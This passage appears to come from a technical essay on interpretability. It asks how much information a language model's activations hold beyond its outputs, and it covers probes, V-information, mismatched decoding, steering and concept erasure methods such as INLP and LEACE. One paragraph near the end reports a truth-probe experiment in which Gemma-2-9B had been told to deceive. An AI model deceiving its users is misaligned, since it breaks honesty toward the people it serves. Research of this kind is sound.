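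Three of the four methods for ranking answers use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth is a linear probe on the model's vectors for the question together with a proposed answer. The probe ranked answers better than the other methods in all three models. The average relative improvement was 40%, with 14% for Llama-3-8B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

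Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal ranking that beats every possible ranking based on output probabilities. They tested three such output-based rankings, none of which was trained on labeled examples, unlike the probe. Calibrating any one of them wouldn't narrow the gap with the probe, because calibration doesn't change the order of the answers. But a trained readout that combined all three, or used the probabilities of other words, might narrow it.

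The 9% also involves two different tasks. The probe is given the right answer and has to recognise it, while the model has to recall it from the question alone. Many people who can't remember who wrote a novel would recognise the name on a list. A vector computed with the proposed answer in the input may therefore carry information about its correctness that no vector carried while the model was trying to produce an answer.

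More time to compute can have the same effect. In the preprint *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, after the first 10% of its written reasoning on mathematics problems. When they let it continue freely eight times, at least three quarters of the attempts were right on 70% of the problems, but when they forced it to answer immediately, it was right on only 34%. For instance, its forced answer to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100 was 50 instead of −50.

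Wang and Zhu conclude that the model's state encodes answers that forced questioning fails to extract. But a free continuation lets the model work out the answer. The prompt still contains the problem, and the model solves 82% of these problems when it starts from the beginning. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the early reasoning with random tokens, which lowered the success of free continuations by only 2.8 points. They take this to mean that the answer is deeply embedded, but we would expect the same result if the model solved the problem again. The experiment compares a short computation with a long one, and therefore two different families V, so it doesn't show whether the model failed to use an answer it already had.

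### Reading the output as carefully as the activations

A fairer test asks what the activations add to the output. Hewitt and colleagues developed a suitable measure in their work on conditional probing. They wanted to know what a model's vectors reveal about parts of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. With the model's output Y as the baseline instead, the measure is

I_V(R → A | Y) = H_V(A | Y) − H_V(A | Y, R)

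A researcher trains one readout on the output alone and another on both the output and the activations, R. The conditional V-information is how much lower the second readout's average surprisal is than the first's.

For the earlier model that only checks the sign of a number, subtraction gave a gap of −0.2 bits. The conditional V-information is zero, because the number's size adds nothing once a readout has the answer. In general, conditional V-information can't be negative as long as the larger readout can ignore R. If V is also rich enough to compute Y from R, it equals the V-information in R minus the V-information in Y.

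The choice of V still matters, because a weak readout may miss information that the output contains. Suppose the output shows the two coin flips from before, and R also contains a number recording whether they match. Adding R appears to contribute a full bit for a linear readout, but it adds nothing for a readout with one hidden layer, which can get that bit from the output alone. The linear result shows only that the information is easier to read from R than from the output.

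Ghorbani set out to show that motion models contain information that their output doesn't show, and found that most of the apparent hidden information was of this kind. A fifth of the way through generating a motion, a linear probe on the best layer predicted 84% of the variance in the finished motion's balance. Balance calculated from the model's own estimate of that motion predicted 78%, and a linear probe on the estimate predicted 72%. By the usual standard, the layer contained information the output lacked.

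Ghorbani then trained flexible readouts of both and tuned them in the same way on separate prompts. For one of the three models, the results were:

| Property of the finished motion | Score | Estimate | Layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | R² | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Whether the body is in flight | AUC | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| How fast a jumping body falls | R² | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

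(R² is the share of the variance that the readout predicts. AUC is the chance that it scores a random frame in flight above a random frame on the ground.)

For balance and flight, the estimate was at least as informative as the layer. Adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01 in all three models. To test whether the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani hid an artificial signal about balance in the activations, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005, and the same procedure found it. For flight, the AUC was already too close to its maximum to show such a signal, but a comparison among motions from the same prompt did show it. A failure of the method is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of a gain, although a stronger readout of the layers might still find additional information.

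The fall rate of jumps was the exception. Adding the layer raised R² by 0.077, and a second version of the model gave almost the same result. Ghorbani converts such gains into information with a formula for readouts that predict a normal distribution:

½ ln[(1 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.428)] = 0.063 nats, or 0.09 bits

The gain shrank to 0.043 after 40% of the steps and to less than 0.02 by 60%. It has to vanish by the end, because the model computes the finished motion from its estimates. So the layers briefly contain information that the output doesn't yet show. In the third model the gain was smaller, and it disappeared in one repetition of the analysis.

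A linear probe at chance can be just as misleading, as Ghorbani found with the video model Wan 2.1. Earlier researchers couldn't tell physically possible videos from impossible ones with a linear probe on the compressed video, and concluded that the model constructs this information itself. Ghorbani's linear probes also stayed close to chance, at no more than 55%. But when they were given the absolute size of the changes between frames in each part of the picture, they picked the possible video from a pair 78% of the time, which shows that the compressed video already contained the information.

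### Which results show unused information

Ghorbani's objection is weaker when the output is one word from a short list. A motion estimate has hundreds of numbers per frame, and a poor readout can miss much of the information in them. When the output is a single word, a table of correct answers against given answers shows how much any readout could recover. No readout could recover the intonation from DeSTA2.5's answers, because they are all the same.

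| Study | Advantage over the output side | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | None that matters for single-word answers | At least about one bit is missing from the answers with long filler, if the errors follow no pattern |
| Peng and Nuchged | None that matters for single-word answers | One full bit is missing from one model's answers about intonation; the other gaps have no reliable size |
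| Peng and colleagues | Segment boundaries in some tasks | The architecture can extract much more after training |
| Veikherman and colleagues | The object's location | Evidence was present in most errors, if the assumption about the probe holds |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Labeled examples, and the proposed answer | The activations rank answers better than three untrained output scores |
| Wang and Zhu | Further computation | Nothing about unused information |
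| Ghorbani | None | The layers add almost nothing about balance or flight, and about 0.09 bits about fall rate early on |

Even the strongest of these results depend on what counts as the output. A language model's output layer computes a score for every item in the vocabulary, and there are usually many more items than numbers in the final vector. Unless the output matrix has an unusual structure, a linear calculation can recover the final vector from these scores, except for its overall length, which a normalising step typically removes. The final vector that Karim and colleagues probed therefore contains almost no information that the full list of scores lacks. Their experiment compares what the vector contains with the one word the model chooses, and much of the information missing from that word may still be present in the probabilities of the other words.

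## How much does the model's own trained readout recover?

The most direct way to measure the gap is to score a probe, replace its weights with the model's own and score it again. The architecture, the data and the attribute stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the weights. The output layer is the easiest component to test this way because each of its outputs corresponds to a word.

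### A difference between two cross-entropies

As before, the gap is the cross-entropy of the model's own readout, f₀, minus that of the best member of V:

gap = L(f₀) − H_V(A | R)

If V contains the true probabilities p(a | r), no other member can beat them, so H_V(A | R) equals the conditional entropy H(A | R). The gap is then

gap = E[ log₂ (1/f₀[R](A)) ] − E[ log₂ (1/p(A | R)) ]

= E over R of Σ_a p(a | R) log₂ ( p(a | R) / f₀[R](a) )

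The sum in the second line is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from relying on f₀'s probabilities when the true ones are p. The gap is this divergence averaged over the data, and it is zero only if f₀ gives the true probabilities. If V doesn't contain the true probabilities, even its best member diverges from them, and the gap is how much further f₀ diverges.

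Suppose the model's readout always gives a probability of only 60% to the answer in the earlier report that is right nine times in ten. Its cross-entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.795 bits, so it extracts 0.20 of the 0.53 bits available, leaving a gap of 0.33 bits.

This gap arises entirely because the model assigns 60% probability to its most probable answer, which is right 90% of the time. In a softmax over two answers, the probability depends on the difference between their scores, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 here. Multiplying both scores by 5.4 raises the difference to 2.20 and the probability to 90%, which closes the gap. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy remains 90% if the model always picks that answer. If the model instead samples from its probabilities, accuracy rises from 58% to 82%.

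Now suppose that the readout is reversed and gives 60% to the opposite of the report. Its cross-entropy is 1.26 bits, so it recovers −0.26 bits, which is worse than ignoring R and giving each answer 50%. A positive multiplier can at best raise this to zero bits, by shrinking the readout's scores towards zero. Recovering the 0.53 bits takes a negative multiplier, which changes every answer.

### Fixed decoders in information theory

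Engineers face a similar problem, called mismatched decoding, when a receiver can't use the best decoding rule, perhaps because the noise is unknown or the computation is too slow. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) describes a receiver with a fixed formula q that scores how well each possible transmitted symbol fits the received one. The receiver multiplies these scores along each candidate message and picks the message with the highest product. The engineers can change only the codebook, the list of signals that stand for messages. The mismatch capacity is the highest rate at which they can send information while making errors as rare as they like.

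This capacity is unknown in general, as *Bit-Interleaved Coded Modulation Revisited* (2008) notes, so engineers work with lower rates that they can prove to be achievable. The simplest is generalised mutual information (GMI). *Coarse Network Coding* (2010) gives the standard formula, which becomes the following if A is what the sender transmits, R is what arrives and q is the probability that the readout assigns:

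GMI = max over s > 0 of E[ log₂ ( q(A, R)^s / Σ_a′ p(a′) q(a′, R)^s ) ]

Raising a probability to the power s multiplies its logarithm by s, so s acts as the multiplier in the example. The choice of s doesn't affect the receiver's decisions, because the receiver picks the highest score and a positive power never changes which score is highest. For the readout with 60% confidence, the formula gives 0.20 bits at s = 1 and 0.53 bits at s = 5.4. For the reversed readout, the GMI is zero.

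When all values of A are equally likely, the GMI is therefore the own-readout information after the best rescaling. It can't exceed the V-information if V includes the rescaled readouts, as the family of linear softmax readouts does. But engineers reach the GMI as a communication rate by spreading each message over many transmissions so that the errors average out. A model reads R only once before answering, so its GMI measures how informative its scores are, not how often it will be right.

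### Speech and images read by a text model

In the preprint *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026), the fixed decoder is a language model that receives speech or images. An encoder turns the recording or picture into vectors, and an adapter converts these into input that the language model processes with weights trained mostly on text. Billa defines an accessibility gap, I(R; A) − GMI. Because the gap is measured from the mutual information, I(R; A), it also includes information that no readout with the model's architecture could extract.

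Billa doesn't compute the GMI of any model, and the printed formula can't give a positive value. It compares the average log probability over cases with the same right answer to the log of the average probability over those cases, and the first is never larger than the second. The standard formula instead compares the right value with alternatives drawn independently of it. Billa's theorem on how much information can be lost to a mismatch is about the printed formula, so it doesn't directly apply to the standard GMI.

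The experiments use linear probes instead. They compare two versions of the vision-language model Prismatic that share an adapter design, a language model (Vicuna-7B) and a training recipe, but use different image encoders: SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and DINOv2, which was not. Between the adapter and the last layer, a probe's accuracy at counting the objects in a picture rose by 8.2% of its starting value with SigLIP and by 3.4% with DINOv2. Its accuracy at identifying the object's category rose by 1.9% with SigLIP and hardly changed with DINOv2.

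Billa concludes that the bottleneck is how the language model scores its input. The comparison can't establish this, because it varies the encoder. It does show that vectors from a text-trained encoder become somewhat easier for a probe to read as they pass through the language model. But a probe on the last layer doesn't measure what the output layer extracts.

A training experiment with Ultravox, a speech model, is more informative about the gap. Ultravox correctly identified which of six emotions a speaker was expressing 17.3% of the time, about chance, and mostly answered "neutral". Billa then trained a low-rank correction (LoRA) on the emotion task. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, which limits the change to a few directions, here 16. Applying these corrections to the language model's attention weights raised accuracy to 61.8% on held-out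 recordings.

The encoder and adapter didn't change, so the language model received the same vectors as before. A linear probe on those vectors was right 62.1% of the time. A small correction therefore made the model's answers about as accurate as the probe's, although the probe read only an average over positions and a better one might have found more. By Fano's inequality, the corrected model's answers carry at least 0.74 of a possible 2.58 bits about the emotion. The lower bound for the original answers is almost zero, but they may carry more, so the gain in bits is uncertain.

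### Scoring the readout layer by layer

Few studies put the two sides of the gap in the same units. The preprint *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does so at every layer, in nats. Dai and colleagues want to know what traces a text leaves in a model that has trained on it. Their attribute is the next token in the reference solution to a mathematics problem, and they compare three cross-entropies:

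| Readout | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Baseline | How common each token is |
| Linear probe | The layer's vector, read through trained weights |
| Logit lens | The layer's vector, read through the model's own final normalising step and output layer |

The decodable score is the baseline's loss minus the probe's, and the used score is the baseline's loss minus the logit lens's. The difference between them is therefore the lens's loss minus the probe's. All three readouts are restricted to the same list of tokens, which has 1,328 tokens for problems from the AIME competition.

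Before further training, the decodable score was positive from the early layers on and rose before levelling off. The used score started below zero and caught up with the decodable score in deeper layers. Dai and colleagues then trained the model on some of the problems, by fine-tuning it on the solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reconstructing them. Across layers and methods, the decodable score changed by −0.10 to +0.05 nats, while the used score changed by about −0.75 to +0.25, though they also report a low of −0.83 in the later layers. Reinforcement learning caused the large drops, and fine-tuning raised both scores slightly.

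Dai and colleagues infer that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model reads out information it already has. The numbers fit that, but a model can have a lower used score without extracting less about the problem. In a separate experiment, they rewarded Qwen2-7B only for correct final answers. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 54.9% on the first pass to 71.8% on the second, while its loss on the reference solutions grew by 0.56 nats. The loss may have grown because the model came to prefer other wordings or became more confident. Training ran until the entropy of the model's outputs fell below half its initial value, so confidence must account for some of the increase in loss. Rescaling the scores before comparing them would show how much.

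The absolute size of the difference is hard to interpret at both ends of the network. The early layers write in a different basis from the one the output layer reads, so a poor score there may only mean that later layers have not yet converted the information. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on changes during training. At the last layer, the difference turns negative, as if the model extracted more than the ceiling. They attribute this to the probe's limited rank, which restricts the number of directions its weight matrix can use.

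However, according to the paper's appendix, only the probe for a third dataset had such a limit, and the probes for the mathematics problems had full rank. A shortage of data is a more likely cause for those, since the AIME probe has more than five million weights and each run drew only 32 problems. A linear probe also cannot reproduce the model's normalising step.

Another test suggests that the probes extracted less than they could have at every layer. Dai and colleagues tried a tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the last and then applies the model's own output layer, and it scored higher than the probe throughout. Apart from the normalising step, a tuned lens is a linear softmax readout, so a well-trained linear probe should have done about as well. The decodable scores are therefore too low to serve as the ceiling, and Dai and colleagues treat them as a lower bound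 on the information available.

### How the output layer learns to read

In theory, there should be almost no gap at the last layer of a finished model when the attribute is the next token. For fixed final vectors, the next-token loss is a convex function of the output matrix, so once training has settled, no other matrix would do better on the training text. This ignores weight penalties and models that use the same matrix for input and output. We should expect a gap early in training, before the matrix has settled, or when the data or the attribute differs from what the model was trained on, as with Ultravox and emotion.

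The gap exists early in training. The preprint *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of language models trained for 143,000 steps with published checkpoints. After 1,000 steps, the 1-billion-parameter model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The output layer from the end of training, applied to the same vector, produces "are".

Such a swap changes only the weights and holds R and the architecture fixed, so it tests for the gap directly. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, He and colleagues read the vectors from step 256 with the output layer from step 1,000. The loss fell by 1.50 nats (2.16 bits) per token, compared with 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) for vectors from step 512. The later output layer is a member of V, so the gap at those steps was at least as large as these drops.

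Swapping in an output layer from another checkpoint can also miss a gap that a newly trained readout would find. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, but the model's own choice between verb forms was at chance. The best output layer from any other intermediate checkpoint was also at chance. The vectors separated singular from plural along a direction that none of those output layers used.

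To test whether the delay depends on how fast the output layer learns, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that layer's learning rate. The slower the layer learned, the further the model's predictions initially lagged behind a probe. The lag had closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fourfold rates and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate, and the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once. In the larger models too, once the output layer had reorganised early in training, each checkpoint's own output layer or that of a neighbouring checkpoint read its vectors best.

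### Correcting the readout to predict steering

The same comparison can predict whether steering will work. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations to make some output more likely, such as "Paris" instead of "London". *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa's second preprint of 2026, compares two accuracies at each layer. One is the accuracy of the logit lens. The other is the accuracy when a small neural network corrects the layer's vector before the model's own output layer decodes it. Billa calls the difference the probe gap.

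In the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, the accuracies of the corrected readout and the logit lens can be far apart. Billa tried five kinds of question, including geography and sequences such as the days of the week. On the sequences, the corrected readout was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens was never right before layer 18. Steering at layer 13, halfway through the network, had no effect on the sequences. Across 24 simpler two-way concepts in five models, the logit lens's peak accuracy across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

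Part of that correlation comes from concepts on which both numbers are near zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two models but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Lens accuracy is the main predictor. The probe gap helps explain the failures by separating concepts that a layer doesn't yet represent from those it represents in a form the output layer can't read. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) adapts the method to a type of failure on medical questions, using an ordinary linear probe instead of the corrected readout. The probe scored above 0.8 and the logit lens about 0.59, but steering didn't fix the errors.

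The probe gap can include both linear and nonlinear corrections, because the small network can make both, though Billa takes a large gap as a sign that the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. For geography at layer 22, a tuned lens, which corrects the vector only linearly, raised accuracy from 26.0% to 69.8%, so a linear readout with different weights could recover much of the information. Some of the gap may also come from memorisation, because the formula for the corrected accuracy averages over all the prompts, including the 80% the network trained on.

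### A graded test

These experiments change the model's readout by different amounts, from nothing at all to a newly trained network. Arranged in order, such changes would show what the gap consists of. Each stage includes everything the previous one allows:

| Stage | What training may change | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | L₀ |
| Rescaled | One positive multiplier for all the scores | L₁ |
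| Corrected | Also a low-rank addition to the weights | L₂ |
| Retrained | All the weights | L₃ |

The gap is then a sum of three parts:

gap = (L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃)

The first bracket is the loss from miscalibration, where the readout ranks the answers sensibly but with the wrong confidence. The second is the loss from misalignment, which a small rotation of the weights can fix. The third is the remaining loss, which takes a more thorough change to fix. No published study seems to take one readout through all four stages and report the losses in bits.

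The rescaled stage could also include an offset, a separate constant added to each value's score. In an example from the preprint *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives the answer 0 a score of 0, and gives the answer 1 a score of −2 when A is 0 and −1 when A is 1. It therefore always answers 0, although its scores determine A exactly. Adding 1.5 to the score for the answer 1 makes every answer right, but multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change any answer.

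The table shows how many bits of information each stage extracts for this readout and for three that read the nine-in-ten report. One of the three gives the report the ideal weight but also gives the same weight to an unrelated coin flip.

| Readout | Frozen | Rescaled | Rescaled with offsets | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence in the report | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 60% confidence in the opposite | −0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
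| Report plus coin flip | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha's example | −0.04 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-flip readout shows that the order of the stages changes how the gap is split between them, but not its total size. The coin flip makes the readout overconfident, so halving its scores gains 0.09 bits, which the test counts as miscalibration. If the researcher had removed the coin flip first, that step would have closed the whole 0.36-bit gap and left nothing to gain from rescaling.

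The low-rank stage is useful only for attributes with many values. For a yes/no attribute, a linear readout depends on a single direction, the difference between the weights for "yes" and "no". A rank-one correction can replace that direction, so it amounts to full retraining. With 50 possible values, full retraining can change up to 49 directions, so a correction of rank two or three is informative if it closes most of the gap.

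Later stages also have more weights to fit, so a shortage of data hurts them more. Ravulapalli and Chadha had this problem when they compared decoders trained on a model's final vectors with decoders trained on its scores for 25 candidate answers. On questions that a fully trained Pythia-1.4B had got wrong, the decoders trained on the vectors had no detectable advantage (the difference in loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162). But with only about 20 training examples per answer, the comparison could have missed a real advantage. The earlier safeguard of starting from the component's own weights would also reduce this problem if each stage started from the weights of the one before.

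### Components without labels

The graded test needs a readout whose outputs already stand for values of the attribute. The output layer has one for anything the model can express in a word, but most components don't. An attention head, for example, adds a vector to the residual stream, and none of the vector's entries is labeled "plural". Attention weights do point to particular words, so researchers could score BERT's heads as syntax trees, but the weights have no such natural reading for grammatical number or the truth of a statement.

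A small classifier trained on the head's output would supply the missing labels, but it would be another probe. The researcher can also score the model's final answers, as in the emotion experiment. These provide proper labels, but the readout then includes all the later layers, so the gap is no longer specific to the head.

The logit lens needs no new weights because it assumes that the head writes in the form the output layer reads. Suppose a head writes +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones along a direction the output layer ignores, and a later feed-forward block turns this value into a preference for "are" or "is". The logit lens then recovers zero bits about grammatical number from the head's output, even though the model's choice of verb depends completely on that output.

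## What does removing the information show?

A removal intervention can detect information that only later layers read, which the logit lens misses. The researcher edits R so that a probe can no longer decode A from it, runs the rest of the model on the edited vectors and checks whether the output gets worse. The test's reliability depends on how close the edit comes to removing A and nothing else. Its results are also in different units from the ceiling.

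### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the algorithm behind most early experiments, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes/no attribute, a linear classifier has a single weight vector w, and its decision depends only on the component of R along w. Subtracting that component makes the classifier useless:

R′ = R − w (wᵀR) / (wᵀw)

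Another linear classifier may still be able to predict A from R′, so the researcher trains one, subtracts its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the most common value of A.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors that carry gender associations. A linear classifier initially distinguished male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so INLP had removed only the information that linear classifiers could extract.

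An example with two dimensions shows what else INLP can remove. Suppose A and n are each −1 or 1, n is random and unrelated to A, and R is the vector (n, n + A). A linear classifier recovers A by subtracting the first number from the second, so w = (−1, 1).

| n | A | R | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
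| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After one round, a classifier that answers 1 whenever the numbers exceed 1 is still right in three out of four cases. INLP therefore runs a second round, which deletes everything, including n. A model that used only n would then fail, even though it had never used A.

### LEACE

The last column comes from least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived as a single formula. The two-number example is theirs too. For a yes/no attribute the formula reduces to

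R′ = R − c · [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − μ) ] / [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c ]

Here μ is the mean of R, Σ is its covariance matrix, and c is the covariance of R with A. The vector c points from the average vector for one value of A towards the average for the other. In the example, μ is zero, c is (0, 1), and the fraction equals the second number minus the first, which is A. LEACE measures A in the same way as the classifier but subtracts it only from the second number, where it was added, so the first number keeps its full information about n. The edit moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1, the minimum for an edit of this form. Deleting the second number would move them by 2.

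Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear readout can predict A better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of A. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each vector with the average for its value of A can't increase a linear readout's average loss. If those averages are all equal, the readout then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant guess. LEACE makes the averages equal on the data used to fit it, so the V-information for a linear softmax readout is exactly zero on that data.

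Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection based on the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer's vectors and passed the result to the output layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input words were not masked in this test, and BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time when its vectors were unchanged.

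| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal, % | Word accuracy, random directions removed, % | Word accuracy, property removed, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation to the parent word | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 5.26 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 44.16 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 27.73 |
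| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 9.42 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 | −0.46 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 | −0.46 |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases well above chance, but BERT's last step, predicting the word, didn't need them. Part of speech mattered a great deal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that syntactic relations are also important, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But this removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which left almost nothing with which to predict a word, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 82 points. When they repeated the test with the target words masked, INLP, the removal method, removed all the dimensions, so the random control scored exactly the same as the real edit.

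Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance (a rank correlation of 0.085, p = 0.87). With six properties, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. The result also depends on measuring importance by the raw drop, which grows with the number of directions removed. If importance is measured as the difference from the control instead, the rank correlation is about 0.6, which could still be due to chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation because they show directly that a property can have high probe accuracy without the model measurably using it.

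Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, approach the same question without removing anything. They compute how sensitive the next-token loss is to small changes along a probe's directions, compared with the directions of a probe trained on random labels. In two Pythia models, probe accuracy mostly rose steadily during training, but for several properties, including part of speech, the sensitivity of the loss peaked early and then fell. Probe accuracy and the loss's sensitivity to the probe's directions can therefore change separately as a single model trains.

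### Grammatical number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue that a removal test needs a task the model can't solve without the attribute. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" and compared the probabilities of "goes" and "go". BERT usually gives the correct verb the higher probability, so it must use the subject's number. The remaining question is which encoding it uses.

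Linear probes recovered nearly all the information about grammatical number from nouns in every layer. At the position of the missing verb, they recovered none in the earliest layers and nearly all of it by about layer 7. Lasri and colleagues then used INLP to remove number from one position and layer at a time. Removing it from the noun lowered BERT's accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it from the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. Information about number evidently moves from the noun to the verb's position before layer 9. The drops in accuracy also matched how much information about number a probe could no longer recover from later layers.

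In their best control, they applied the projection that removes number from verbs to the noun, and the projection for nouns to the verb, and neither did any harm. This is a stricter test than removing random directions, because each projection removes directions that do encode number for other words. The result makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the effects. It also means that a researcher who relied on a probe trained on verbs would look at the wrong directions in a noun.

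### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

Work on newer models has moved from removing whole attributes to removing finer features. For the truth probe described in the first section, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of the 16,384 directions, or features, it has learned. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in them affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features high on the probe's list alone flipped 6% of the answers, and deleting features high on both lists flipped 13% to 27%. Both results are well above the 1% flipped by deleting 16 random features.

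Tiwari and colleagues also deleted the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18% of the answers, so the direction as a whole does affect the model's answers. A feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to whether it matters, partly because alignment ignores how strongly the feature is active. When they selected 16 features by both alignment and activity, deleting those features flipped 17.6% of the answers. These results all come from one layer of one model, released in 2024.

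These flip rates don't measure how many bits the model extracts, because an edit that reversed every answer would flip 100% of them and leave the information in the output unchanged. The flip rate also doesn't rise steadily as more features are deleted. Deleting 96 of the 126 features that rank high on both lists flipped 31% of the answers, but deleting all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features push the answer in the opposite direction.

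Tiwari and colleagues report enough detail about one run to estimate how much information the model's answers carried about the truth. The model had been told to deceive. Deleting the features changed 86 of its 800 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. If half of the statements were true, the model called 79% of the true statements and 98% of the false ones "True" before the deletion, and 62% and 96% after it. The information per answer would then have risen from 0.08 to 0.14 bits. The model called more true statements false, so its answers became a slightly better guide to the truth when reversed.

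### Damage to information that comes along with the attribute

Removing information overstates how much the model uses it when the edit also damages something else the model needs. Suppose A is the grammatical number of the subject and B is that of the nearest noun, each coded as −1 or 1, and the two agree in 90% of sentences. R has one coordinate for A and one for B. The task is to report B, and the model does so with 99% confidence, using only B's coordinate.

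INLP deletes A's coordinate first. The remaining coordinate still predicts A 90% of the time, so INLP deletes it too, and the model's accuracy falls to chance. A researcher would conclude that the model depends entirely on A, even though the model never reads it.

LEACE does less damage, but it still does some. It sets A's coordinate to zero and replaces B's with B − 0.8A. The new coordinate always has the same sign as B, so none of the model's answers change. But where the two attributes agree, the coordinate shrinks in size from 1 to 0.2, and the model's confidence falls from 99% to about 71%. Its average loss rises by 0.42 bits, although again the model doesn't use A.

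In real models, too, the results depend on the removal method. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in theory and by experiment that INLP damages useful parts of the vectors unrelated to the attribute. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its greatest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words after subtracting the random control, so a good control may correct for part of INLP's damage.

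Belrose and colleagues then removed part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted each edit after applying the earlier ones, because an edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older method that provides the same guarantee with a larger edit. The last row is the loss from predicting tokens by frequency alone.

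| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the models seem to rely on directions that encode part of speech. But SAL raised LLaMA-7B's loss by about two and a half times as much as LEACE did for the same attribute. Belrose and colleagues infer that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the role of part of speech. LEACE's figure may still be too high, because words of different classes also differ in meaning, position and frequency, and no edit can equalise the class averages without changing some of that information.

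### Copies the edit doesn't reach

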